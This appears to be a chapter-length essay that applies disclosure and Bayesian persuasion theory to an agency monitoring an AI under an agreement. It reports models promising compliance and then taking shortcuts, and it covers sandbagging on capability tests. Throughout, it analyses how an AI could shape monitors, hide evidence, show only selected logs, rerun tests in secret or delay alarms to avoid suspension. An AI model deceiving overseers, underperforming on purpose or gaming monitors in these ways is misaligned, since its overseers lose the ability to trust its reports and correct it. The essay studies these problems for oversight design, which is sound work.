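The 2021 manuscript traces part of the gap between theory and results to senders who behave as if they had no commitment at all, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. A superintelligence seems less likely to miss the advantage of commitment than a student playing for $2 a round. The receivers' sensitivity to wording carries over more directly, because people would still be reading the reports.

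### Systems that agree and then do something else

Language models already make assurances that don't match what they do. *The Compliance Gap*, a May 2026 preprint by Kwan Soo Shin, covers 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions. In a typical task, the user tells the model to open each of fifty files individually. The model agrees, then summarises all of them with a single batched command. Shin compares what the model promised with a log of its commands.

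Under default conditions, none of the six main models followed the instruction in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and then took the shortcut every time. Newer systems have since replaced the six models, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Compliance also varied with the task, from 97 percent when models were asked to keep an audit trail to 4 percent when they were asked to mask private data. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance with the file instruction rose from 0 to 75 percent. This suggests that the models took an easy route when one was available, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

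Shin goes further and claims that no observer, human or machine, could ever detect the gap from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that no analysis of a text can extract more information about the model's behaviour than the text contains. That is true, but it doesn't imply that the text contains no information about the behaviour.

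Suppose an error is hidden in the thirty-seventh file, and models that open every file mention it 90 percent of the time, while models that take the shortcut mention it 10 percent of the time. A mention would then raise the agency's belief that the model complied from 0.6 to 0.93. Shin's own benchmark plants errors in the files to check that the model did the work, which makes sense only if a model's output can provide this kind of evidence. The argument better supports the weaker claim at the end of the abstract, that the gap is "not reliably recoverable from words alone".

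The human results don't settle the matter either. Nine people who read only the text failed to recognise any of 15 compliant sessions. A reader who suspected every session would get the same score, and would be right about every session in which the model took the shortcut. The nine also agreed with one another little more than chance would produce, but agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Language models given the same job recognised 40 percent on average and 60 percent at best. The observers Shin tried performed poorly, but their results can't establish a limit on all future observers.

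The strong claim becomes more accurate as the model becomes more capable. A system that can predict what an honest account of the work would look like can write that account without doing the work. If the imitation is perfect, the agency learns no more from the text than from any other cheap talk.

Shin's remedy is to audit the log of commands, which the surrounding software records independently of what the model writes. That independence is a reasonable assumption for the models in the study, but a superintelligence might run the software or find a way into it. The log would then be another report with some probability of being genuine. In the running example, that probability has to be at least 5/6 in the cases where the AI has broken the terms.

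## When the AI can withhold evidence or choose the tests

An AI that can't alter a log might still refuse to hand it over. Economists call evidence verifiable if its holder can hide it but can't forge it, like a signed certificate or a sealed recording. Two papers from 1981 show that hiding such evidence can be useless, even to someone with something to conceal.

### Why silence can amount to a confession

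Suppose every compliant AI holds proof that it complied, and a violator can't get such proof. A compliant AI shows its proof because the agency will then let it continue. Only violators stay silent, so the agency can infer a violation from silence. It continues with the 60 percent that complied and suspends the rest. Its payoff is 0.6, the same as under full disclosure, without designing a test or threatening anyone. The AI also gets 0.6, slightly less than the 2/3 it would get by designing the evidence itself.

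The argument also works when the truth can take more than two values. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anything up to 100 apples. He may leave the label blank or write "at least six", but he may not lie. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written seven. They take a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

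Economists call this process unravelling because it starts with the best cases and works down. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among the silent is 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better if they revealed theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, so the next group reveals its grades, and this continues until silence implies the lowest grade.

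Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But both estimates average to her prior expectation, as in Bayes plausibility, so they must be equal, and the salesman hides nothing that would change her estimate.

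If this argument always held, an agency would need only a rule against forgery, since a duty to disclose would add nothing.

### When a compliant AI may have no proof

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his own model makes an equally strong assumption, that the buyer can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. In Smith's account, one standard explanation from this work is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

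Suppose a compliant AI has proof of compliance only half the time. If the prior probability of compliance is 0.6, then 30 of every 100 cases involve a compliant AI without proof and 40 involve a violator. When the AI stays silent, the posterior probability of compliance is 30/70, or 0.43, and the agency suspends. At a prior of 0.95, 47.5 of every 100 cases involve a compliant AI without proof and 5 involve a violator, so the posterior after silence is 0.905. This is above the threshold, so the agency continues, and a violator can avoid suspension by staying silent.

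| Prior | Chance that a compliant AI has proof | Posterior after silence | Agency's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.905 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the higher prior, the agency's payoff of 0.5 is what it would get with no evidence. The proofs that some AIs show make no difference, because the agency would have continued anyway. Silence would lead the agency to stop only if compliant AIs had proof more than 10/19 of the time, or about 53 percent.

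An AI that the agency doesn't yet trust benefits when proof is easy to get, because its payoff rises with the share of compliant AIs that can show proof. An AI that the agency already trusts does better when proof is scarce, and its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.57 if proof became available 60 percent of the time. It might therefore resist a routine that produced proof automatically, and it would have this motive even before knowing whether it would comply.

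Even a small chance that the sender has no evidence to show can let it hide a lot of bad news. Suppose an AI's conduct has a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and half the time the AI has a verified copy of it. In equilibrium, the AI hides any score below a cut-off, which equals the score the agency expects when the AI shows nothing. Smith's formula gives a cut-off of 41 here, although the hidden scores average only 21. If the AI lacked a copy just 10 percent of the time, it would still hide every score below 24.

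How often a compliant AI has proof depends partly on what the agreement requires. An AI that must keep certain logs can produce them, but a compliant AI that must not copy itself would have to prove that it never did so anywhere, and it may have no document that shows this. Unravelling should therefore work better for duties than for prohibitions, though the prohibitions may matter most.

Uncertain timing can create the same doubt. Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that investors can't predict, so a company that has announced nothing may still be waiting for results. An agency that lets an AI audit itself "when ready" gives it a similar excuse for reporting nothing.

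### Other reasons to stay silent

A sender may also have to pay to disclose his result. In the models Smith covers, he then hides it unless it is good enough to justify the expense. With the same evenly spread scores, a sender whose cost is worth 10 points hides every score below 20. Smith cites studies of companies that black out parts of contracts they must file, and of managers who decline to give figures, places or dates on calls with investors.

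An AI company might have an honest reason to withhold proof, such as the risk of leaking the weights or exposing a security weakness, but a violator could give the same reason. If half of all compliant AIs had to withhold their proof for such reasons, an observer who saw no proof would reach the same posteriors as if that half had no proof to show.

Unravelling also requires the sender to know what the audience counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers audiences whose preferences are uncertain. Suppose an AI could prove that it spent half its computing power on testing itself. One reviewer might find this reassuring, while another might see it as an unexplained use of computing power. If the AI couldn't tell which reviewer it would face, it might prefer to say nothing, even with a clean record.

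Good news can also reflect badly on the sender. To (2005) studies cases where the receiver also has some private information about the sender. Among senders with good news, the worst then has the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look too eager. A sender whom people already expect to be good may keep quiet. The paper concludes that a third party can solve this by disclosing the news, or a rule can require the sender to disclose it. This is an argument for mandatory disclosure that Grossman's model doesn't supply.

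Doubt about whether the evidence exists doesn't always give the sender a reason to withhold it. Gao and Lu (2024) study an investor who finds some evidence about a company, looks for more information to interpret it, buys or sells the company's shares and then decides what to publish. She always publishes the initial evidence, although the market isn't sure that she has any. Unlike Dye's manager, she can choose before publishing whether to profit from a rise or a fall in the share price. The AI in the running example resembles the manager, since it gains only if the agency continues.

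Sometimes the parties can't verify a fact but will later see one of its consequences. In Grossman's example, a car's build quality is hard to describe, but its breakdowns are easy to observe. The seller can then offer a warranty, and buyers infer poor quality if he offers less than a full one. An AI might similarly accept a penalty if some sign of a violation appeared later. This goes beyond Bayesian persuasion, which rules out payments, and it works only if humans can still collect the penalty when the sign appears.

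### Choosing not to know

The sender in Bayesian persuasion avoids unravelling in a different way. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version of their model in which the sender publicly chooses an evidence design, privately sees the result, and may then conceal all or part of it but can't misstate it. They prove that the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as when he must report every result.

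In the running example, the AI chooses the monitor that clears every compliant AI and one violator in six. If the monitor raises an alarm, the AI can withhold the result. But the agency knows that the monitor has run and that the AI would have shown an "all clear", so it treats silence as an alarm. Withholding the result therefore leaves the AI's payoff at 2/3.

Unravelling makes the sender disclose every result it has, but the sender can still arrange not to produce a result in the first place. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their sender, unlike those in earlier models of this kind, can choose in advance to be imperfectly informed. If an AI has conclusive proof of its conduct, it ends up revealing everything, and the agency gets 0.6. If it chose a less informative monitor, it still reveals everything the monitor produced, but the agency gets zero.

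An AI almost certainly knows what it did, whereas a tobacco company may not know what a study it never commissioned would have found. But the AI's knowledge helps the agency only if the AI can prove what it knows. By choosing at the start which records will exist, the AI can ensure that nobody ever has better evidence than the monitor's report.

A right to see all existing records would therefore give the agency less than it seems to. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar point about the prosecutor's duty of disclosure under *Brady*. Because he would have to disclose an unexpected witness's testimony even if it hurt his case, their result depends more on his control over what evidence is created.

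The equivalence also depends on the agency knowing which design the AI used, including how many times it ran. Suppose a violator can secretly rerun the monitor, with independent results, and show only an "all clear". With two runs, 31 percent of violators get at least one "all clear", and the posterior should be 0.83. With five runs, the figures are 60 percent and 0.71. An agency that believed it was seeing the only run would continue in both cases, losing 0.5 points per arrangement with two runs and 1.55 with five. A public register like those for clinical trials would prevent this if the AI had to enter every run before starting it.

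### When the choice of test is itself a clue

So far the AI has chosen its evidence design before it had a chance to break the terms. Now suppose it chooses a test afterwards, when it knows whether it broke them. The agency sees which test the AI picked and then sees the true result.

If a conclusive test is available, a compliant AI can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by taking it, so it never accepts less. A violator would fail that test, but if all compliant AIs take it, a violator that asks for a different test reveals that it is a violator. Violators therefore have to copy whatever compliant AIs do, and the outcome depends on what the agency expects.

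If the agency expects every AI to take the conclusive test and treats any other request as a sign of violation, every AI takes it and the agency earns 0.6. The agency's suspicion is reasonable because only a violator could gain by avoiding the test. But if the agency expects every AI to choose the monitor that clears one violator in six, and draws no conclusion from that choice, every AI chooses the monitor and the agency earns nothing. A compliant AI gets 1 in both cases, so it has no reason to help the agency reach the better one. With a prior of 0.95, the agency's payoff similarly depends on how it interprets the absence of a test. It earns 0.5 if it accepts this as normal and 0.95 if it treats it as a sign of violation.

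The AI's choice of test is a weaker clue when even the best test makes mistakes. Suppose the strictest test never clears a violator but wrongly fails one compliant AI in ten. A compliant AI would now also prefer the lenient monitor, which always clears it. An agency that saw an AI ask for the lenient monitor couldn't tell whether the AI was a violator avoiding detection or a compliant AI avoiding a false alarm. By insisting on the strict test, the agency would earn 0.54 instead of zero, but it would suspend 6 compliant AIs in every 100 arrangements.

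### Showing the best of many logs

An agency may also be unable to read all the available evidence. Milgrom studies a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's observations. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones he has. The buyer therefore assumes that anything the salesman left out is no better than the worst item he reported.

The harm from this selection can be large. Suppose an AI has ten daily logs. Each log is independently clean with probability 95 percent if the AI is compliant and 50 percent if it is a violator. The agency has time to read a few, and every one it reads is clean.

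| Clean logs the agency reads | Posterior if the AI picked them | Posterior if the agency drew them at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.897 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

Three clean logs are enough for the agency to continue if they were drawn at random, but they are very weak evidence of compliance if the AI picked them, because 95 percent of violators have at least three clean logs out of ten. The agency would need eight clean logs picked by the AI to be as willing to continue as it is after three random ones. If it mistook three picked logs for a random draw, it would lose 2.8 points per arrangement, which is nearly as bad as continuing with everyone.

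The random draw helps only if the AI can't predict it. An AI that knew which three days the agency would read could behave well only on those days.

Selection can sometimes help the receiver. Suppose that on each day a compliant AI has a 10 percent chance of producing conclusive proof of its compliance, and a violator never can. If the agency reads one log at random, it finds proof from a compliant AI one time in ten and earns 0.06 on average. If the AI picks the log, a compliant AI can show proof 65 percent of the time, and the agency earns 0.39. The AI's knowledge of its own records helps the agency find rare evidence that no violator could have, but it harms the agency when violators also have some good days to show.

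### Hiding ability instead of conduct

Tests of what an AI can do produce verifiable evidence in the same sense, because an AI can deliberately fail a test but can't pass one that is beyond its abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. It treats an AI's abilities as certificates that the AI can withhold but not counterfeit, so a more capable AI can imitate a less capable one but not the reverse. In this model, humans move first by committing to a rule for what the AI may do after each test result, and the AI then decides how well to perform.

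Their simplest application concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Each situation has a best action θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which the AI can see and the humans can't. The humans lose the square of the distance between the AI's action and θ. The AI wants to overshoot θ by its bias b, and loses the square of the distance between its action and θ + b. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The humans can only set a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit or a restriction on tools.

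If the humans knew b, they would set the cap at 1 − b, so a more biased AI would get a tighter cap. A cap restrains the AI only when θ is high enough that the AI would otherwise exceed it, and the best cap equals the average θ in those cases. The humans don't observe b, but in this example they know how bias varies with capability.

Suppose first that more capable AIs are more biased. In one illustration, capability ranges from 0.5 to 1 and bias rises with it from 0.1 to 0.3. Humans with full knowledge would cap the most capable AI at 0.7 and an AI with a capability of 0.78 at 0.78, so the most capable AI would do better by scoring 0.78. Any rule that tightens the cap as scores rise rewards poor performance. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, a single cap for all AIs is the best the humans can do, so the evaluation doesn't help them. In the illustration,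 that cap is about 0.75 if all capabilities in the range are equally likely.

Now suppose that bias falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as capability rises. The most capable AI gets the loosest cap, 0.9, so it has no reason to hide its ability. Less capable AIs are more biased and would like that cap, but they can't pass the tests required to get it. The humans do as well as if they knew each AI's capability and bias. In general, this happens exactly when the cap the humans would set with full knowledge never falls as capability rises. If bias is highest at middling capability, the best rule gives AIs in the middle range the same cap and loosens it for those that prove they are highly capable.

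The AI companies' own safety policies are rules of this kind because they link deployment to measured capability. Bergemann and colleagues cite policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Such policies could reward underperformance if a model would rather avoid the safeguards. Bergemann and colleagues also cite experiments in which models performed worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability. They add that a model needn't understand its situation to behave this way, because repeated training can favour models that happen to underperform on the tests that matter.

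The two results give opposite advice, and which one to follow depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased. The humans in the example know this, but nobody knows it for a superintelligence, and a capability test can't determine it. The example also requires AIs that differ in ability. When every AI can pass every test, as Bergemann and colleagues assume in another application, any AI can present itself as any other. If all the AIs are superintelligent, ability tests would not help the agency separate those that mean to comply from those that don't.

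### Reading silence too kindly

Unravelling also requires the receiver to be suspicious enough of missing evidence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of earnings forecasts by company managers, presents a model in which share prices don't fully reflect the bad news that a missing forecast implies. This reduces the pressure on managers to disclose, so fewer of them do.

In the running example, this mistake matters most when the agency continues by default, as it does at a prior of 0.95. Suppose compliant AIs have proof 90 percent of the time, but the agency thinks the figure is 50 percent. The posterior after silence should be 0.66, but the agency calculates 0.905 and continues. It earns 0.5 per arrangement, when it could have earned 0.855 by suspending every silent AI.

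The agency might never find this out. If producing proof takes any effort, compliant AIs will stop producing it once silence is enough. Then every AI is silent and 95 percent of them are compliant, so the agency's experience seems to justify its leniency, even though it no longer gets the evidence that would have exposed the other 5 percent.

Too much suspicion can also hurt the agency. Suppose the prior probability of compliance is 0.95, but only one compliant AI in ten could prove its compliance. An agency that treated silence as proof of noncompliance would have an expected payoff of 0.095, compared with 0.5 if it ignored the silence. So the agency needs to know how often a compliant AI would have proof, and the AI probably knows this better than the agency does.

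Smith points out that managers often announce bad news when standard models predict they would hide it. He cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who estimated such models and found that they couldn't account for how often this happens. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet, or that the news may affect their business in other ways. Those motives depend on courts and on future dealings, which might not constrain a superintelligence.

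## When the AI itself decides whether to comply

So far, the 60 percent chance of compliance has been fixed, and the monitor has affected the agency's beliefs but not the AI's behavior. If the AI can choose whether to comply, the agency's prior has to be a forecast of that choice.

### What makes compliance pay

Suppose continuing is still worth 1 to the AI and violating the terms is worth an extra g, which it keeps even if the agency then suspends it. A compliant AI always gets an "all clear", and a violator gets one with probability b. If the agency continues after every "all clear" and suspends after every alarm, complying earns the AI 1 and violating earns it g + b. Complying pays only if

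1 − b ≥ g

The left side is the probability that the monitor catches a violation. The monitor that clears one violator in six catches 83 percent of them, so it deters any AI with g below 0.83. If g is above 1, even a perfect monitor can't deter the AI, because it loses less from suspension than it gains from the violation. A superintelligence might be in that position if a single violation could free it from needing human permission. Deterrence is much easier if suspension also cancels the gain. Violating then earns b(1 + g), and the same monitor deters any AI with g below 5.

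An AI that designs the monitor before choosing its conduct can have good reason to make it strict. Suppose the agency knows that g is 0.5. If the monitor caught fewer than half of violations, the agency would expect the AI to violate and would suspend it, leaving the AI with a payoff of 0.5. If the monitor catches at least half, the AI complies, the agency continues, and both get 1. Providing no evidence no longer works, even for an AI that the agency trusts at 0.95, because the AI would lose nothing by violating and the agency would have no reason to trust it.

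This result depends on the agency knowing g. Suppose instead that g is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5, and that the AI designs the monitor before learning g.

| Share of violators cleared | Share of AIs that comply | Posterior after "all clear" | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 63.3% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 14.7% | 56.9% | 0.90 | 0 |
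| 20% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A looser monitor hurts the agency by clearing a larger share of violators and leading more AIs to violate. The AI chooses a monitor that clears 14.7 percent of violators, because its expected payoff rises up to that point, and the agency again gets nothing. At 20 percent, the posterior would be only 0.85 even if AIs expected the agency to continue after an "all clear", so the agency suspends every AI and no AI has a reason to comply.

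Distrust can also be self-fulfilling under a stricter monitor. If the AI expects to be suspended whatever the monitor reports, it violates, so the agency is right to suspend it even after an "all clear". Only a perfect monitor rules this out, because its "all clear" proves compliance.

### When compliant AIs sometimes fail

Real instruments produce both false alarms and missed violations. Suppose a compliant AI triggers an alarm 10 percent of the time, a violator gets an "all clear" 20 percent of the time, and g is 0.5. If the agency suspends after every alarm, complying earns the AI 0.9 and violating earns it 0.7, so it complies.

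But an agency that is sure the AI complied must conclude that any alarm is false. Continuing is then worth 1 to the agency and suspending is worth 0, so it ignores the alarm. An AI that expects this will violate the terms, because the agency won't suspend it. The earlier monitor avoided this problem because it never raised a false alarm.

The agency could avoid this problem by binding itself to act on alarms, perhaps through a law or an automatic shutdown. The AI then complies, and the agency gets 0.9 on average because it suspends a compliant AI one time in ten. Acting on only five alarms in seven, chosen at random, is just enough to deter this AI and raises the agency's average to 0.93. The promise is hard to keep because the agency would have to suspend an AI it believes is innocent, and each exception would look sensible on its own.

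Without a promise, there is an equilibrium in which the AI violates with probability 1/73, just often enough that an alarm lowers the agency's belief in compliance to 0.9. At that belief the agency is indifferent between suspending and not suspending, so it can suspend after an alarm with probability 5/7, which makes the AI indifferent between complying and violating. The agency's payoff is 0.86. The AI need not choose at random, because the 1/73 can also represent the agency's uncertainty about what kind of AI it is dealing with.

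In this equilibrium, the AI doesn't violate more often when violating is more tempting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the AI still violates one time in 73, but the agency acts on six alarms in seven instead of five. The violation rate depends on how much the agency would lose by continuing with a violator and how accurate the monitor is. Doubling the false alarm rate to 20 percent raises the violation rate to one in 37. If g is above 0.7, the original monitor can't deter the AI even when the agency acts on every alarm.

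### A school, a student and a firm

*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) adds hidden effort to the standard model. Economists call it moral hazard when one party's conduct affects another who can't observe it. The paper's introductory example reuses the courtroom numbers, but a school that grades a student replaces the prosecutor, and a firm that may hire him replaces the judge. The school and the student each get a payoff of 1 if the firm hires him.

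If the student's chance of being skilled is fixed at 0.3, the school does as the prosecutor did. It gives good grades to 3 in 7 unskilled students as well as to all the skilled ones, and the firm hires 60 percent. Now suppose the student is skilled with probability 0.3 only if he works, which costs him 0.2, and is certainly unskilled if he doesn't. With x as the share of unskilled students who get a good grade, he works if

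0.3 + 0.7x − 0.2 ≥ x

This holds only if x is at most 1/3. The school therefore inflates fewer grades, and the firm hires 53 percent of students. After a good grade, the firm's belief that the student is skilled is 9/16, so it strictly prefers to hire him, whereas in the original example it was indifferent.

The firm benefits because the school has to motivate the student as well as persuade the firm. The firm loses this benefit if the school can change its grading policy after the student has decided whether to work. The school would then return to its 3 in 7 rate, where working is worth 0.4 to the student and shirking is worth 0.43. At best, the student would work five times in six, the firm would hire half of students, and the firm's gain would fall to zero. This is a reason to fix an AI's monitoring policy before the AI chooses its conduct and to prevent the AI from loosening the policy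 later.

Boleslavsky and Kim prove that a design that reveals nothing produces no effort in their general model. If there are two states, full disclosure produces the most effort. But when there are more states and the receiver has two actions, a coarser report can produce more effort.

An example with the three-state payoffs from earlier shows why. Continuing gives the agency 1 after full compliance, −3 after a minor breach and −19 after a serious one. Suppose that without care, the AI fully complies 25 percent of the time, commits a minor breach 5 percent of the time and a serious one 70 percent of the time. With care, which lowers the AI's payoff by 0.55, the figures are 75, 15 and 10 percent. Under full disclosure, the agency continues only after full compliance, so care raises the chance that it continues by 50 percentage points, which is too little for the AI to take care. If the monitor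 reports only serious breaches, care raises that chance by 60 points and the AI takes care. The agency then gets 0.30 on average, compared with 0.25 under full disclosure, even though it sometimes continues after a minor breach.

In the school example, different parties choose the grading policy and the effort, but an AI might choose both. Boleslavsky and Kim also cover this case, with a payoff that has diminishing returns to the receiver's trust. Suppose the agency sets the AI's autonomy, m, equal to its belief that the AI complied. The AI chooses the probability e of avoiding a breach, and its payoff is 1 − (1 − m)² from autonomy minus 0.4e² for effort.

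If the agency can't observe the AI's effort e, the AI's best plan is to comply 83 percent of the time and run a monitor that catches 71 percent of breaches. If the agency can observe e, the AI complies only 71 percent of the time and runs no monitor. The agency bases its trust on that effort, so the AI doesn't need to produce evidence about results. Observing an AI's effort could therefore give humans less compliance and less information.

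### Telling the AI when someone is watching

An agency with few inspectors can also use persuasion on the AI itself. *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) describes a driver who parks illegally unless she thinks the chance of a penalty is at least one third. The city has enough inspectors to penalise her only one time in four. If it says nothing, she parks illegally. If it always tells her whether an inspector is nearby, it deters her one time in four.

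The city does best by announcing a high likelihood of a penalty whenever an inspector is nearby and two thirds of the time when none is. The warning is then accurate one time in three, which is just enough to deter her, and she hears it 75 percent of the time. Otherwise the city tells her that enforcement is "as usual", and she correctly concludes that no inspector is nearby. This is the prosecutor's method with the enforcer as sender, and the same formula gives the 75 percent (0.25 divided by 1/3).

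The driver can't see the inspectors, but an AI might be able to infer from other clues whether anyone is inspecting it. The warning would then add nothing, and deterrence would fall to the 25 percent that full disclosure achieves. The warnings also work only if the city keeps to its messaging policy. Hernández and Neeman think it would, because drivers who discovered that it hadn't would stop believing its warnings.

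The method also works only if enforcement has almost no effect until it reaches a critical amount, and then has a large one. Hernández and Neeman cite some evidence for this from policing. Doubling patrols across parts of Kansas City in the 1970s had almost no measurable effect on street crime, but doubling them at crime hot spots in Minneapolis cut total crime by 6 to 13 percent.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear uses police patrols on a road to ask whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. Kamenica restates the road problem as Bayesian persuasion, where the police design the evidence by choosing how predictable the patrols are. If speeding is tempting enough, partly predictable patrols work better than fully random or fully predictable ones.

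The same problem arises for an agreement with 20 terms when the agency can check only four. Suppose the agency penalises the AI by 1 for each violation it finds. If breaking a term is worth 0.1 to the AI, the agency should keep its choice of terms secret, because a 20 percent chance of a check is enough to protect all 20. If breaking a term is worth 0.4, secrecy protects none. Announcing the four terms protects only those. The agency does better by publishing a list of ten terms and drawing the four from it at random, which gives each listed term a 40 percent chance of a check and protects all ten. Lazear similarly finds that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students for whom learning is costly.

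Zhu (2018) describes long-term relationships in which better monitoring lowers the worker's effort and leaves the employer worse off. The result depends mainly on the employer seeing the evidence privately and making reports about it that nobody can verify. An agency that kept its findings secret and announced only its verdicts could face the same problem.

### Alarms that arrive late

An agreement with an AI would probably last for many periods. *Beeps* (Ely 2017) studies a sender who privately watches a fact change over time and sends messages to someone who acts on their current belief in each period. In the main example, an office worker stops working to check his email once he thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. His employer wants him to keep working and controls when the computer beeps.

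In the AI's version, suppose that violations again begin by chance, with probability 0.05 in each period, and never end. The agency suspends once its belief that the AI is in violation passes 0.10, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.9 for its belief that the AI is complying. If the AI sends nothing, the agency's belief that it is in violation rises each period by 5 percent of the gap between that belief and 1.

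| Period | Belief in violation before any message | Chance of an alarm | Belief in violation if no alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0975 | 0 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 4.7% | 0.10 |
| 4 and later | 0.145 | 5% | 0.10 |

The AI raises no alarm for two periods because the agency would continue anyway and an early alarm would only end the arrangement sooner. From the third period, it raises alarms just often enough that the agency's belief falls back to 0.10 when it hears none. Every alarm is genuine, but in each period the monitor exposes only about a third of the violations under way.

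With no evidence, the agency would continue for two periods. It would continue for an average of 19 periods if the AI reported each violation as soon as it began, and 21 under the AI's best design. Suppose the agency's usual payoffs from continuing, 1 with a compliant AI and −9 with a violator, now apply in every period. Its total payoff would be 19 with prompt reports but only 0.525 under the AI's design, all of it from the first two periods. The AI's design adds only two periods to prompt reporting, but the agency loses nearly all of that payoff because the AI is in violation during them.

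In Ely's continuous-time version, the best beep comes after a delay. The same rule works almost as well in the example, where an alarm that rings exactly two periods after a violation begins would keep the agency's belief at 0.0975 and the arrangement going for 21 periods on average.

If the agency began with the running example's prior, a 0.4 probability that the AI is already in violation, staying silent would be a bad strategy for the AI. It would instead start with its best one-time design and then hold the agency's belief at 0.10 in the same way.

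Ely also considers facts that can change back. Suppose a suspended violator returns to compliance with probability 0.2 per period. The AI's best design always announces a return, but it also falsely announces one for 1 in 36 of the violators that haven't returned. After an announcement, the agency's belief in violation is exactly 0.10, so the agency lifts the suspension. Someone who checked only the alarms would find no errors, because the errors are in the announcements of a return to compliance.

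The AI can stay silent for longer if the agency tolerates a single breach. Ely analyses a worker who checks his email only when he suspects that at least two messages have arrived. If breaches begin at the same rate and the agency acts when it thinks two or more are at least 10 percent likely, the AI can stay silent for ten periods before the agency acts. With three or more states, the belief can also move back and forth across the threshold by itself, which makes the best design much harder to find. Ely points to independent work by Renault, Solan and Vieille that analyses the many-state problem in more detail.

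In *Feedback in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo classify both models as having a short-sighted receiver, who considers only the current period. An agency that looked ahead would notice that the arrangement was worth nothing to it after the second period.

Late alarms do much less harm when the AI chooses whether to violate and values its future. Suppose an alarm always rings two periods after a violation begins, complying is worth 1 per period to the AI, and the AI values each period 5 percent less than the one before. Complying forever is then worth 20 to it. Violating gives it two more periods and then nothing, so it complies unless violating adds more than 9.3 per period. If the AI valued each period only half as much as the one before, an extra 0.34 per period would be enough to make it violate. So the same delay might do the agency no harm or lose it nearly everything,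 depending on how much the AI values its future.

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2023) works out the best monitoring when the supervisor designs it. To keep a worker exerting effort indefinitely, the best monitor produces rare bad news that ends the relationship immediately, and this news becomes more precise and less frequent over time. An outsider might find it hard to tell this monitor from the AI's, since both report rarely and the arrangement ends when they do. But Wong's supervisor chooses the timing to sustain effort, while the AI in Ely's model chooses it to delay suspension.

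### Inspections at random times

In *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study when to inspect if inspections are costly and conduct is hidden. Some inspections are announced and others are surprises. Their examples include financial audits of start-ups, safety checks on machinery and stress tests of banks.

The answer depends partly on whether an inspection can detect past conduct. Suppose the agency can carry out one conclusive inspection every ten periods, and the AI again values complying forever at 20. If violations leave no trace, an inspection every tenth period deters the AI only in that period. If the agency instead inspects at random, with a 10 percent chance each period, a violation carries a 10 percent chance of losing 20, so the AI complies as long as a violation is worth no more than 2.

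If violations leave lasting traces, a predictable inspection will find them, and the AI gains only the time until the next one. That can still be enough time for it to do something the agency can't reverse. Random timing also has a weakness, because the AI may learn of an inspection from the preparations for it.

### What a clean record shows

Under the AI's best design in Ely's model, the agency's belief in violation is 0.10 after three periods without an alarm and still 0.10 after 300. New violations keep starting, and the AI releases only enough evidence to offset their effect on the agency's belief, so the agency can't use the length of the record to judge whether the AI is in violation now.

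A long record can be much stronger evidence if the AI's conduct is fixed and the monitor's errors are independent. With the monitor that clears one violator in six, the first "all clear" leaves the agency's belief in compliance at 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.98. But if the monitor clears a violator because it can't detect that kind of violation, it will clear the same violator every time, so the belief stays at 0.9 however long the record grows. An agency that can't tell the two kinds of error apart shouldn't count repeated reports as independent evidence.

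The AI might also be waiting for a good opportunity to violate. Suppose 60 percent of AIs always comply, and the other 40 percent comply until such an opportunity appears, which happens with probability 0.01 per period. Even with a monitor that catches every violation, 50 clean periods raise the agency's belief that its AI always complies only from 0.6 to 0.71. The belief reaches 0.9 after 179 clean periods.

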